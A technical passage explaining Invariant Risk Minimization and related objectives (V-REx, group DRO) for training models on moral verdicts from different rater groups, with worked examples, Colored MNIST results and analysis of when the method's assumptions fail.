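The symbol $\nabla_{w|w=1}$ denotes the slope with respect to $w$ at $w=1$. If the slope of group $e$'s error is not zero, multiplying all the model's scores by a number slightly above or below 1 would reduce that error. In that case, 1 is not the best classifier for the group, and the penalty is positive.

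In the comment example, IRMv1 can find the invariant rule from only two groups. Let the score be $a$ times harm plus $b$ times anger. The slope in each group is then proportional to

$$\sigma^2\,(a^2+2ab+2b^2-a-2b)+b^2.$$

This can be zero for both $\sigma^2=10$ and $\sigma^2=20$ only if $b=0$, which leaves $a=1$ or $a=0$. The error term is lower at $a=1$, the invariant rule. But the invariant rule has a lower total than the ERM rule only if $\lambda$ is above about 41.

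For verdicts coded as 0 and 1, with cross-entropy as the error measure, the slope has a simple form. If $p$ is the probability of "wrong" that corresponds to the score $\Phi(X^e)$, the slope is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p-Y^e)\,\Phi(X^e)\big].$$

Suppose a model detects only that a case is about lying, and the two groups are equally large. ERM makes it predict 55%, halfway between group A's 69% and group B's 41%. Its score is then $\ln(0.55/0.45)\approx0.20$, so the slope is $-0.028$ in group A and $+0.028$ in group B. The slopes cancel in the pooled data, so ERM leaves the model unchanged. IRMv1 squares them before adding, which gives a penalty of about 0.0016. A model that distinguishes serious lies from white lies has a slope of zero in both groups.

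The same model could also avoid the penalty by giving every case a score of 0, thus predicting 50% throughout. Its slope would be zero, although the groups' real shares still differ. As with an empty representation, only the error term can prevent this. It does so here if the model can learn to recognize severity, which would lower its total error across the two groups from 1.39 to 0.83. If the model could recognize only the topic, predicting 50% would raise the total error from 1.38 to just 1.39, and training with a large $\lambda$ would lead to that solution.

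A slope of zero is also a weaker requirement than the original constraint. Lai and Wang (2024), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model*, point out that the slope can be zero at a maximum of the error as well as at a minimum. This can't happen with cross-entropy and a single multiplier, because the error is then convex in $w$. But the multiplier tests only whether the scores are too large or too small overall. If they are too high for some cases and too low for others, the slope can be zero even though a more flexible classifier would fit the group better.

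Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020) avoid the penalty in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*. Applied to moral labels, their method would give each rater group its own classifier and use the average of these classifiers for every prediction. Training updates the classifiers in turn, each to lower its own group's error. If training reaches a point where changing any one classifier can't lower its group's error, the average must be the best classifier for every group, because changing any one classifier can produce any average. This satisfies the original IRM constraint. The argument also holds for many nonlinear classifiers. In their experiments, the method was about as accurate as IRMv1 or better, and its results varied much less between runs.

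### Estimating the penalty from small batches

Training software works through the data in small random samples called mini-batches, so it has only a noisy estimate $\hat g$ of a group's true slope $g$. Squaring a noisy estimate gives too high a result on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g^2]=g^2+\mathrm{Var}(\hat g).$$

In the model that recognizes only the topic of lying, group A's true squared slope is about 0.0008. With ten labels per batch, the extra term is about 0.0009, so more than half of the measured penalty would be noise. The extra term also grows with the size of the scores, so minimizing it would push the model towards less confident predictions even where the groups agree.

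Arjovsky and colleagues solve this by drawing two separate mini-batches from each group and multiplying their slopes:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g_1\hat g_2]=g^2.$$

Multiplying the average slopes of a group's loss on two separate batches gives an estimate of the squared slope. The noise in one batch is unrelated to the noise in the other, so it cancels on average. The code in "Invariant Risk Minimization" shuffles a group's data, puts alternate examples into two halves, and multiplies the average slopes of the halves. A single product can be negative, but the average over many batches is correct.

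Shuffling moral labels requires more care because each rater supplies many of them. If an unusually strict rater has labels in both halves, that rater's strictness affects both slopes, and their product includes it as if it were a trait of the group. Putting all of a rater's labels in the same half removes this problem.

### Colored MNIST

The best-known test of IRMv1 is Colored MNIST, in which Arjovsky and colleagues added a misleading colour to images of handwritten digits. They made each environment as follows:

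1. Give the digits 0 to 4 the label 0 and the digits 5 to 9 the label 1.
2. Flip 25% of the labels at random.
3. Colour the image red if the label is now 1 and green if it is 0, but use the wrong colour in some cases: 20% in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment.

Because of the flipped labels, a model that uses only the shape of the digit can be right at most 75% of the time. Colour alone is right 80% and 90% of the time in training, but only 10% of the time in the test. It therefore plays the part of the angry comment, an effect of the label that predicts it better than the real cause does. The results, averaged over ten runs, were:

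| Model | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Best possible using shape alone | 75 | 75 |

IRM's accuracy was about 17 percentage points lower than ERM's in training and 50 points higher in the test. Colour and shape allow a training accuracy of at most 85%, and ERM slightly exceeded that, so it must also have memorized some images.

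The IRM model still used colour to some degree. Its test accuracy was 6 points below that of the greyscale model and varied more between runs (a standard deviation of 2.5 points versus 0.4). The remaining instability was greatest among images with extreme scores. Arjovsky and colleagues suspect that there were too few such images to estimate small differences between environments. They had tens of thousands of digits, whereas UniMoral has fewer than 1,500 choices per language.

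The experiment was also favourable to IRM. The digits and the rate of flipped labels were the same in every environment, and the shortcut reversed in the test rather than only weakening. Nobody knows how to delete every misleading cue from a description of an act, so moral text has no equivalent of the greyscale model to show what a perfect result would look like.

### Two related objectives

Researchers often compare IRM with two methods that look at the size of each group's error instead of its best classifier. *Variance risk extrapolation* (V-REx), which *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) introduced, penalizes differences between the errors of the $m$ groups:

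$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e=1}^{m}R^e(\Phi)+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R^1(\Phi),\dots,R^m(\Phi)\big).$$

With a large $\beta$, V-REx equalizes the groups' average errors. *Group distributionally robust optimization* (group DRO) minimizes the largest of them:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \max_{e}\ R^e(\Phi).$$

Group distributionally robust optimization equalizes errors across groups only as far as this helps the group with the highest error. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) give each group a weight and raise the weights of high-error groups during training, so that those groups have more influence on the model.

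In the comment example, neither method finds the invariant rule. The last column gives the error in the new group that writes no comments:

| Method | Weight on harm | Weight on anger | Error, $\sigma^2=10$ | Error, $\sigma^2=20$ | Error in new group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 18.8 |
| Group DRO | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 19.1 |
| V-REx, very large $\beta$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
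| IRM, very large $\lambda$ | 1 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 10 |

Group DRO chooses the best rule for the noisier group, and that rule relies on anger even more than the ERM rule does. V-REx uses anger alone, because only that rule has a finite error that is equal in both groups however noisy the condemnation is. The invariant rule has unequal errors only because one group's verdicts are harder to predict. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* gives the same explanation for V-REx's poor results in simulations where the noise in $Y$ varied between environments.

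This could easily happen with moral labels. If one group receives clear cases and another receives dilemmas, even a perfect model of a shared labelling rule will have a higher error on the dilemmas. V-REx would then make the model's predictions for the clear cases worse. The problem is smaller when the groups rate the same items, although one group may still be more divided than another. However, V-REx did better than IRM on versions of Colored MNIST whose environments also differed in their mix of digits or colours. Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Variance Penalization*, argue that V-REx lacks a theoretical justification and propose a slightly different variance penalty, with a theory-based way of setting its strength.

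### A recipe for moral text

No published recipe exists for applying IRMv1 to moral verdicts, but the formulas and experience from other tasks suggest one. The text of each case goes into a pretrained language model such as BERT (the encoder), and a final layer outputs a single score. The raters' group must not be part of the input, and the text should not reveal it. If the encoder received each UniMoral dilemma in the rater's own language, it could learn a separate rule for each language. If each rule matched its group's frequencies, then among the cases that the model scored at 80%, 80% of the verdicts in every group would be "wrong". The penalty would then be zero even if the model gave different verdicts on the same dilemma in Hindi and in Russian. Using one version of the text for all six groups prevents this.

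The next step is to compute each group's cross-entropy loss from its individual labels, along with the two-batch penalty. The IRM formula gives all groups equal weight, which can matter as much as the penalty. In the earlier example, where one group supplied four fifths of the labels, ERM on the pooled data predicted 26%, whereas equal weights would give 50%. A fair comparison therefore also needs an ERM model with equal group weights, because an apparent benefit of invariance might otherwise come from the weighting.

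Equal weights also give each label in a small group more influence, which makes those labels easier for the model to memorize. For group DRO, Sagawa and colleagues compensate by adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of a group with $n_g$ examples, where $C$ is a constant the researcher chooses. The added term is larger for smaller groups, so the method gives them more weight than it would based on their training loss alone. On a dataset of bird photographs, the adjustment raised accuracy on the worst group from 84.6% to 90.5%.

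The penalty strength $\lambda$ has no standard value. Arjovsky and colleagues' sample code uses the equivalent of 100,000, while *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* settled on 0.1 for a set of ordinary images. In that paper's Colored MNIST experiments, both IRM and V-REx worked best when the penalty started low and rose sharply after about 100 passes through the data. If it rose earlier, the model had not yet learned any useful features and tended to give every image the same prediction. Much later, the model had memorized the training data, and both the errors and the slopes were too small for the penalty to have any effect. The paper suggests raising the penalty when accuracy on the training data begins to exceed accuracy on new cases from the same environments. This rule was based on the Colored MNIST runs, so it may not carry over to a pretrained language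 model, which usually needs only a few passes.

Memorization is also a problem for text. Sagawa and colleagues trained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When they trained until the model fitted almost every example, group DRO reached 66.4% accuracy on the worst group and ERM reached 65.7%. When they stopped early, group DRO reached 77.7% and ERM reached 66.0%. With individual moral labels, the error can't fall to zero because raters disagree about the same text, but the model can still memorize how often raters judged each case to be morally wrong.

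The researcher also has to choose $\lambda$ and the schedule without looking at the held-out population, or the final test will overstate how well the model generalizes. In their simulations, Arjovsky and colleagues used one of the three training environments to choose $\lambda$. The equivalent for moral labels is to reserve one rater group for this, which is a large loss when a dataset has only six.

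## Checking whether moral verdicts meet the method's assumption

IRM can find a stable labelling rule only if one exists. For moral labels, this means that the content of a case must have the same effect on the chance of a "wrong" verdict in every rater group. Labels for photographs of cows usually meet the equivalent requirement, but moral verdicts can violate it in several ways.

### What may change between environments

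Arjovsky and colleagues describe the process that generates the data as a set of causes and effects, and each environment as the result of an intervention that changes part of this process. Let $\mathrm{Pa}(Y)$ stand for the direct causes of the label $Y$. Their Definition 7 treats an environment $e$ as valid if it meets three conditions:

1. The causes and effects do not form a loop.
2. The expected label given its direct causes does not change: $\mathbb{E}[Y^e\mid \mathrm{Pa}(Y)]=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid \mathrm{Pa}(Y)]$.
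3. The variance of the label given those causes stays within a finite range.

Anything else may vary, including which cases a group receives and which incidental features go with them. If verdicts are coded as 1 for "wrong" and 0 otherwise, the expected label is the probability of "wrong". The second condition therefore requires two groups to call a case wrong equally often when the causes of the verdict are all the same.

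The second condition holds the labellers fixed, but they change when rater groups are the environments. In the dialogue that ends the IRM paper, one speaker argues that human annotations usually have a stable relation to the input, provided that the annotation process is nearly deterministic and "shared across environments". The other concludes that ERM should then do well. If rater groups don't share a labelling rule, the second condition fails. If they do share one and also label the same cases, their environments are identical and IRM can't improve on ERM. IRM is best justified in a separate-item design with a shared rule, because shortcuts then come only from the cases.

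Counting the rater's moral outlook among the causes can make Definition 7 hold, but the model reads only the text of the case, and the best prediction from the text can still differ between groups. Suppose that in both groups, 80% of people who care strongly about purity call some act wrong, compared with 20% of everyone else. If 70% of group 1 and 30% of group 2 care strongly about purity, then $0.7\times0.8+0.3\times0.2=62\%$ of group 1 and 38% of group 2 will call the act wrong. Definition 7 holds because people with the same outlook respond alike in both groups, but the best prediction from the text is 62% in group 1 and 38% in group 2.

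*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026), a study of IRM on text, draws the same distinction for hidden causes in general. If a hidden cause becomes more or less common, the conditions of Definition 7 still hold, although the best prediction from the model's inputs may change. If the hidden cause's effect on the label changes, the conditions fail, and IRM has no stable relationship to find. For example, one group might contain more people who care about purity, which is the first kind of change, or its members who care about purity might judge more harshly, which is the second. A model that reads only the moral cases can't tell which of these has happened.

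### Careless answers

The third condition lets groups differ in how noisy their labels are, which works for numerical labels. If raters score an act at 7 out of 10 with errors that average zero, larger errors leave the expected score at 7. A yes/no verdict can only be off by being the opposite verdict. If a careless rater flips the intended verdict with probability $\eta$, the share $p$ of "wrong" verdicts becomes

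$$p'=(1-\eta)\,p+\eta\,(1-p)=p+\eta\,(1-2p).$$

If labels flip at random with probability $\eta$, a share $p$ becomes $(1-\eta)p+\eta(1-p)$, which equals $p$ only if $p$ is one half. With $\eta=0.1$, a share of 90% falls to 82% and a share of 10% rises to 18%. Random flipping therefore changes the expected label, not just its variance, and breaks the second condition.

Exact IRM can discard a distinction that both rater groups draw if one group draws it less carefully. Suppose that half of the cases are of a kind that 90% of people consider wrong and the other half are of a kind that 10% consider wrong. Both groups hold these views, but the raters in group 2 flip a tenth of their verdicts at random. Group 2 then labels the first kind wrong 82% of the time and the second kind 18% of the time, so a representation that separates the two kinds fails the IRM constraint. The constraint holds only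 if the representation merges them, and the best prediction is then 50% for every case.

Experiments with IRM tend to exclude this problem by design. In Colored MNIST, Arjovsky and colleagues flip 25% of the labels in every environment. Grunenwald and colleagues varied the share of flipped labels and found that IRM's accuracy barely fell, but their two training environments always had the same share, so they did not test groups that differ in care. *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning* kept the natural errors in its toxicity labels instead of adding artificial ones. It warns that these errors are probably uneven, because annotators are more likely to call a comment toxic if it concerns certain minorities, which may make the stable pattern harder to find.

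Researchers could estimate carelessness by showing each rater some cases twice. A rater whose answers flip independently with probability $\eta$ will contradict themselves with probability $2\eta(1-\eta)$, which is 18% for $\eta=0.1$. The formula above then gives the intended share, $p=(p'-\eta)/(1-2\eta)$. This correction assumes that flips are equally likely in both directions and unrelated to the case. The estimate of carelessness will be too low if raters remember their first answer.

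### What a zero penalty requires when groups share cases

In a shared-item design, we can use algebra to work out from the IRMv1 formula what the method does when groups' labelling rules differ. The results in this part and the next two are derived this way, not taken from a published theorem or an experiment. They assume two equally weighted groups, plenty of labels, a model that can give any score to any kind of case, and a $\lambda$ large enough to force the penalty to zero. A smaller $\lambda$ gives a compromise between these predictions and those of ERM.

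Let $p_1(x)$ and $p_2(x)$ be the probabilities that a rater from each group calls case $x$ wrong, and let $d(x)=p_1(x)-p_2(x)$ be the difference. Let $f(x)$ be the model's score for the case, which is the log-odds of "wrong", and $p(x)$ the corresponding probability. With cross-entropy, the slope in group $e$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p(X)-p_e(X))\,f(X)\big].$$

A zero penalty requires this slope to be zero in both groups. Since the groups label the same cases, the average runs over the same $X$ in both, and subtracting one slope from the other leaves

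$$\mathbb{E}\big[d(X)\,f(X)\big]=0.$$

So the disagreement between the groups, weighted by the model's scores, must average to zero. If the groups agree on every case, $d(x)=0$ throughout, so every model satisfies the equation and IRMv1 gives the same result as ERM.

Many models satisfy the equation, and training should choose the one with the lowest error. It has a simple form. If a model satisfies the equation, so does any multiple of it, which means that the lowest-error model can't improve by multiplying its scores. Its average slope is therefore zero, and since the equation makes the two slopes equal, both are zero. At this minimum, the gap between the model's probability and the average of the two groups' probabilities must be proportional to $d(x)$. This gives

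$$p(x)=\alpha\,p_1(x)+(1-\alpha)\,p_2(x),$$

with the same number $\alpha$ for every case. In other words, IRMv1 predicts a weighted combination of the two groups' verdicts and chooses the weight so that the disagreement averages out. ERM with equal group weights always has $\alpha=0.5$.

The weight $\alpha$ can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that minimizing the largest group error amounts to ERM with non-negative weights on the groups. With two groups, this method can therefore only give a result between their verdicts. They argue that such methods interpolate between training environments, whereas IRM can extrapolate beyond them. In the shared-item design, extrapolating means giving one group a negative weight, which can improve the result or make it much worse.

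With more groups, the model has to satisfy one such equation for each independent way the groups differ. If five groups disagree about four kinds of case in four independent ways, the only solution is to predict 50% for everything. Adding environments, which is meant to help IRM rule out shortcuts, can also make the model ignore the content of the cases if the groups' labelling rules differ.

### Prejudice, insight and contested cases

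Suppose the cases come in four equally common kinds. The act does either serious or slight harm, and the description either contains a certain cue or doesn't. Each cell of the table lists the percentages of "wrong" verdicts for serious harm with the cue, serious harm without it, slight harm with it and slight harm without it, in that order.

| Who reacts to the cue | Group 1 | Group 2 | ERM | IRMv1 | $\alpha$ |
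|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only group 1 | 90, 70, 30, 10 | 80, 80, 20, 20 | 85, 75, 25, 15 | 80, 80, 20, 20 | 0 |
| Both, equally | 90, 70, 30, 10 | 90, 70, 30, 10 | 90, 70, 30, 10 | 90, 70, 30, 10 | any |
| Both, group 2 half as much | 90, 70, 30, 10 | 85, 75, 25, 15 | 87.5, 72.5, 27.5, 12.5 | 80, 80, 20, 20 | −1 |

Suppose the cue is that the person who acts has a foreign name, and only group 1 is prejudiced against foreigners. ERM halves the prejudice by averaging the groups, while IRMv1 removes it. This is how the method is meant to work, and nobody has to say which group is prejudiced or what the prejudice is about. Exact IRM also removes the prejudice. Within the cases of serious harm, group 1's 90% and 70% average to 80%, which is group 2's figure, so a representation that contains only the harm satisfies the constraint. Group 1 responds to something that group 2 ignores, which breaks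 the second condition of Definition 7, but in this case the effect cancels when group 1's verdicts are averaged.

Now suppose the cue is that the person affected could not refuse, and that group 1 takes this into account while group 2 overlooks it. The numbers stay the same, so IRMv1 again predicts 80, 80, 20, 20 and discards a fact that most people would consider relevant. The formula contains only the two groups' probabilities of saying "wrong", which don't show whether a cue that moves one group is a prejudice or an insight.

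If both groups react equally to a foreign name, nothing in the labels is unstable, so IRMv1 keeps the prejudice in full. In the last row of the table, both groups share the prejudice but it is half as strong in group 2, and IRMv1 removes it entirely by giving group 1 a negative weight. Any average of the two groups would still be prejudiced. Prejudices shared across societies are therefore less of a problem if their strength varies, at least when the cue raises some probabilities as much as it lowers others.

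The groups may instead disagree about a single kind of case. Suppose that both groups call stealing from a friend wrong 90% of the time, sharing food 10% and breaking a small promise 60%. They differ only about getting a job for a relative, which 80% of group 1 and 40% of group 2 call wrong. ERM predicts 60% for this kind. For IRMv1, $d(x)$ is zero everywhere else, so the equation holds only if the score here is zero, which gives a prediction of 50%.

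A prediction of 50% does not reflect the size of a moral disagreement. If 99% of group 1 and 95% of group 2 called a kind of case wrong, and the groups agreed about everything else, the zero-penalty prediction would still be 50%. Arjovsky and colleagues expect IRM to tolerate small violations of its assumptions, because its objective changes smoothly with the data. This is right for a fixed $\lambda$, since the penalty shrinks as the groups converge. But with $\lambda=100{,}000$, as in their sample code, predicting the average of 97% in this example would incur a penalty of about 60, while predicting 50% would add only 0.28 to the error, so the model would predict close to 50% for cases that almost all raters call wrong.

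### When one group is stricter

In a shared-item design, exact IRM has no solution if one group is more severe than the other, meaning that it calls more cases wrong overall. The constraint requires the groups to call equal shares of cases wrong at every value $h$ of the representation. Because both groups label the same cases, each value of $h$ is equally common in both. Averaging the shares over $h$ therefore gives $\mathbb{E}[Y^1]=\mathbb{E}[Y^2]$, so the constraint can hold only if the groups say "wrong" equally often overall. Otherwise even an empty representation fails, because the best constant prediction differs between the groups.

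This gives researchers a check they can make before training anything. For example, on the Wikipedia comments discussed earlier that both groups had labelled, native English speakers called more comments toxic than non-native speakers did, so exact IRM across those two groups would have no solution. Passing the check doesn't show that the assumption holds, since two groups can say "wrong" equally often while disagreeing about most cases. The check doesn't apply to a separate-item design, where the overall rates may differ only because the cases do, as in the example about lying.

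IRMv1 always has a solution, because a score of zero for every case incurs no penalty. But it behaves strangely when one rater group is stricter than another. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of case, serious harm and slight harm, and group 1 is stricter about both.

| | Serious harm (% "wrong") | Slight harm (% "wrong") |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 90 | 75 |
| Group 2 | 75 | 50 |
| ERM | 82.5 | 62.5 |
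| IRMv1 | 68 | 39 |

The IRMv1 predictions are more lenient than either group. For slight harm, the model predicts that most people will say "acceptable", although at least half of each group says "wrong". This happens because the equation requires $d(x)f(x)$ to average zero. If $d(x)$ is positive for every kind of case, then either some scores are positive and others negative, or all are zero. So the model must predict less than 50% for some kinds of case or exactly 50% for all of them, even if large majorities of both groups condemn them all. The 50% figure, which has no moral significance, matters because IRMv1 tests the effect of multiplying the score, and a score of zero is the only one that multiplication leaves unchanged.

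Severity differences also interfere with the removal of prejudice. In the first table, a foreign name made group 1 harsher in some comparisons and its absence made the group milder, so the group was no stricter overall. A real prejudice would probably just add condemnation. Suppose group 2 calls serious harm wrong 90% of the time and slight harm 50%, regardless of the name. Group 1 gives the same verdicts, except that a foreign name adds five percentage points. IRMv1 then predicts 70% and 30% for people with foreign names, and 90% and 50% for everyone else. It replaces group 1's five-point prejudice against foreigners with a 20-point bias in their favour, which neither group holds.

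A more demanding penalty wouldn't solve the problem. If the classifier could also add a constant $b$ to every score, a zero slope in $b$ would require $\mathbb{E}[p(X)]=\mathbb{E}[p_e(X)]$ in both groups, which is again impossible if the groups' overall rates differ.

### Three possible repairs

The most direct way to handle a severity difference is to give each rater group its own intercept. The model's log-odds become $f(x)+b_e$, where $f(x)$ is shared by all groups and $b_e$ measures how readily group $e$ says "wrong". The invariance penalty applies only to $f(x)$. With these intercepts, 50% is no longer a special value, because $f(x)=0$ can correspond to a different probability of "wrong" in each group.

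In the example with two kinds of harm, a single intercept accounts for the whole difference between the groups. Group 1's odds of "wrong" are 9 to 1 for serious harm and 3 to 1 for slight harm, while group 2's are 3 to 1 and 1 to 1, so group 1's odds are three times as high in both cases. The repair assumes that strictness raises the odds by the same factor for every kind of case. In the example about hiring a relative, group 1's odds are six times as high for that kind of case and the same as group 2's for the others, so an intercept would misdescribe the disagreement. A researcher can check the assumption by computing the odds ratio separately for each topic.

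The model also needs an intercept for any new population. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Crowdsourcing Learning as Domain Adaptation*, addressed a similar problem using news articles in which 47 people had marked the names of persons, places and organizations. They treated each annotator's labels as correct by that annotator's own principles and gave the model the annotator's identity as an input. To predict what an expert would mark, they gave the model the average of the vectors representing the annotators. This produced an F1 score of 77.95 out of 100, compared with 75.28 for training on majority votes and 74.36 for pooling all the labels. Adding expert labels for 1% of the sentences raised the score to 80.97.

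A moral model could likewise use the average intercept of the training groups, or estimate a new one from a few labels. A hundred independent verdicts would give the new population's overall rate of "wrong" with a standard error of at most five percentage points, but the population would then no longer be entirely held out. Zhang and colleagues also had a standard that experts agreed on, and there is no such standard for strictness in moral judgment. Without an intercept, the invariant part can rank cases from more to less wrong but can't determine where wrongness begins.

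Another approach is to discard labels until the groups say "wrong" equally often. *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning* constructs its environments this way, with half of the comments toxic in each. Discarding a random part of a group's "wrong" labels lowers the odds of "wrong" by the same factor for every case, so it has almost the same effect as an intercept. Reducing both groups in the example about harm to 50% "wrong" shrinks the gaps between them from 15 and 25 percentage points to less than 1.5 each. But it also discards 65% of group 1's labels, and the model's output no longer describes how many people would call an act wrong.

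Base-rate matching assumes that the groups' rates differ because one group is uniformly stricter. In the example about lying, they differed because the groups judged different mixes of serious and white lies. Both groups called serious lies wrong 90% of the time and white lies 20%. Matching would change these figures to 80% and 10% in group A and to 93% and 26% in group B, creating a moral disagreement between groups that had agreed.

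Matching is clearly justified in one situation, when the verdict shapes the text rather than the other way round. Suppose people write down cases they have already judged, and the word "callous" appears in 30% of the cases they condemn and 5% of those they accept. If a group condemns half of its cases, a case containing the word has an 86% chance of being one it judged wrong. If the group condemns a fifth of its cases, the chance falls to 60%, even though people use the word in the same way. Grunenwald and colleagues make this argument for text in general, and they kept the classes balanced in their own experiments for this reason. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, by Tachet des Combes, Zhao and colleagues, proposes a formal assumption for related methods that have trouble when label rates differ. In most moral datasets, people judge a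 text that someone else has written, so the reading causes the verdict and the argument doesn't apply.

The crudest fix is to drop the cases on which the groups disagree. This assumes that contested verdicts contain more error than insight, and the abolition of slavery shows that this assumption is risky. In a shared-item design, dropping these cases also defeats the purpose of using IRM, because $d(x)$ is zero for all the remaining cases, the environments are identical and IRMv1 reduces to ERM. The resulting model will still give verdicts on contested cases, based on how their text resembles that of uncontested ones. With only three labels per group, many of the dropped cases would be contested only by chance.

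| Repair | What it assumes | What goes wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Group intercepts | Strictness multiplies the odds of "wrong" by the same factor for every case | Disagreement about one topic looks like general strictness |
| Matched base rates | The same, or that verdicts shape the texts | Groups that received different cases seem to disagree |
| Dropping contested cases | Disagreement is mostly error | Insight disappears, and IRM has nothing left to learn from |

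### A limit on the error when label rates differ

A well-known theorem seems to show that invariance must cost accuracy when label rates differ. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, studied methods that train on one labelled set of data and then adapt to another without labels. These methods look for a representation $Z$ with the same distribution in both sets. Let $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ be the shares of cases that the final model gets wrong in each. The theorem states that

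$$\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2\ \ge\ \tfrac12\Big(d_{JS}(Y_1,Y_2)-d_{JS}(Z_1,Z_2)\Big)^2,$$

provided that the first distance is at least as large as the second. Here $d_{JS}$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance between two distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. If label rates differ and the representation has the same distribution in both sets, the right-hand side is positive, so the model can't be accurate in both.

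IRM requires a different kind of invariance, in which a given value of the representation goes with the same share of "wrong" labels in every group. The value itself can be more common in one group than in another. In the example about lying, the severity of the lie satisfies IRM, although 70% of one group's cases and 30% of the other's are serious lies. The representation then differs between the groups at least as much as the labels do, so the theorem sets no limit. For separate items, the theorem is therefore an argument against matching distributions but not against IRM. Arjovsky and colleagues similarly criticize distribution matching because the distribution of a true cause may change between environments.

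This changes when both groups rate the same cases. Any representation that depends only on the text then has the same distribution in both groups, so the second distance is zero for every model, including one trained with ERM. The theorem applies, but it adds little. Zhao and colleagues assume that each case has a single correct label in each set of data, which for rater groups could be the majority verdict. Suppose one group's majority calls 60% of the cases morally wrong and the other's calls 40% morally wrong. The theorem implies that a model's error rates for the two groups add up to at least 1.5%. Simple counting raises that minimum to 20%, because the majorities must disagree on at least 20% of the cases, and a model that gives one verdict per case will be incorrect for one of the groups each time they disagree.

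Matching the label rates doesn't guarantee a low error either, as Zhao and colleagues show with an example. The inputs are numbers spread evenly between −1 and 0 in the first set and between 1 and 2 in the second. The correct label is 1 for numbers above −0.5 in the first set and for numbers below 1.5 in the second, and 0 otherwise. A model that answers 1 only between −0.5 and 1.5 makes no errors. If a representation adds 1 to the numbers in the first set and subtracts 1 from those in the second, both sets lie between 0 and 1, with identical distributions and equal label rates, but every value has opposite labels in the two sets. The error rates of any model using this representation then add up to 100% across the two sets, although the theorem's lower limit on that sum is zero.

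The same paper gives an upper limit on error that is more useful for moral labels. The error on a new set of data is at most the error on the old one, plus a term for how much the inputs differ, plus a term for how much the labelling rules differ. When both groups judge the same cases, the inputs don't differ, and the last term is the share of cases on which the two majorities disagree. If a model is wrong about 10% of one group's majority verdicts, and a new population's majority disagrees with that group's on 15% of the cases, the model will be wrong about at most 25% of the new population's majority verdicts. Calculating the 15% requires labels from the new population, which a researcher who has trained only on other groups won't have.

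## Why the penalty can fail to find invariance

Even if every rater group follows the same labelling rule, IRMv1 can produce a model that relies on shortcuts. There may be too few groups, a solution may keep the penalty low while violating the exact constraint, or a large network may memorize its training data. In all three situations, the penalty is close to zero at the end of training, so a researcher who watches only the penalty will think the method has worked. Small samples cause a different failure, in which the model stops using the content of the cases.

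### Too few groups

The original IRM paper proves that invariance across the training groups carries over to all other groups, but only for linear representations and only with enough groups. Let $d$ be the number of values that describe each case, and let $r$ be the rank of the representation, meaning how many independent combinations of those values it keeps. The theorem requires more than

$$d-r+\frac{d}{r}$$

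training groups, which must also differ from one another in independent ways. Each such group removes one degree of freedom from the set of representations that satisfy the constraint, until only the invariant ones remain.

The standard version of BERT describes a text with 768 numbers. If the representation keeps 10 combinations of them, the formula gives $768-10+76.8=834.8$, so IRM needs 835 rater groups. If it keeps 700, the formula gives 69.1, so 70 groups are enough. The second requirement is lower because the representation discards only 68 dimensions, but it then removes all the shortcuts only if they lie within those 68. A representation that keeps just a few morally relevant features needs hundreds of groups, and grouping raters by country gives only about 200. The IRM paper calls its theorem pessimistic, since two environments were often enough in its experiments.

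The required number of environments is much higher if features interact. For rules that are polynomials of degree $p$ in $n$ features, *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* gives a number that grows like $n^p$. A rule that deception is wrong only without the other person's consent multiplies two features, so $p=2$. With 768 features, $n^p$ is about 590,000.

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) gives a simpler condition based on the number of shortcuts. In its model, each case has some stable features, whose relation to the label is the same everywhere, and $d_e$ environmental features, or shortcuts, whose relation to the label varies. All the features are normally distributed around means that depend on the label, and data is unlimited. If the inputs are a linear function of these features and there are more than $d_e$ training groups,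 IRM finds the best predictor that uses only the stable features. With $d_e$ groups or fewer, its best solution relies on environmental features.

A small example shows how a shortcut gets through. Suppose that an angry tone and a mention of money are two cues in moral text, each measured by a score with independent noise of standard deviation 1. The score averages $+s$ in cases that raters call wrong and $-s$ in cases they accept, with these values of $s$:

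| Cue | Group 1 | Group 2 | New group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry tone | 1 | 0.5 | −0.75 |
| Mention of money | 0.5 | 1 | −0.75 |
| Sum of the two scores | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |

Each cue is unstable, but their sum predicts the verdict equally well in both training groups, so it satisfies even the exact IRM constraint. Suppose that harm has $s=0.8$ everywhere. A model that uses harm alone is right 79% of the time in every group. A model that uses harm and the sum is right 91% of the time in training, so IRM selects it, but it is right only 36% of the time in the new group. The sum alone reaches 86% in training, more than harm does. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that, with too few groups, a predictor that ignores every stable feature can satisfy the constraint and still be more accurate than the invariant one. A third training group in which both cues had $s=1$ would reveal that the sum is unstable,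 because the cues' $s$ values would add up to 2 instead of 1.5.

They also object to the theorem in the IRM paper. The number of environments it requires falls as the rank of the representation rises, but nothing in the IRM objective makes training choose a high-rank representation.

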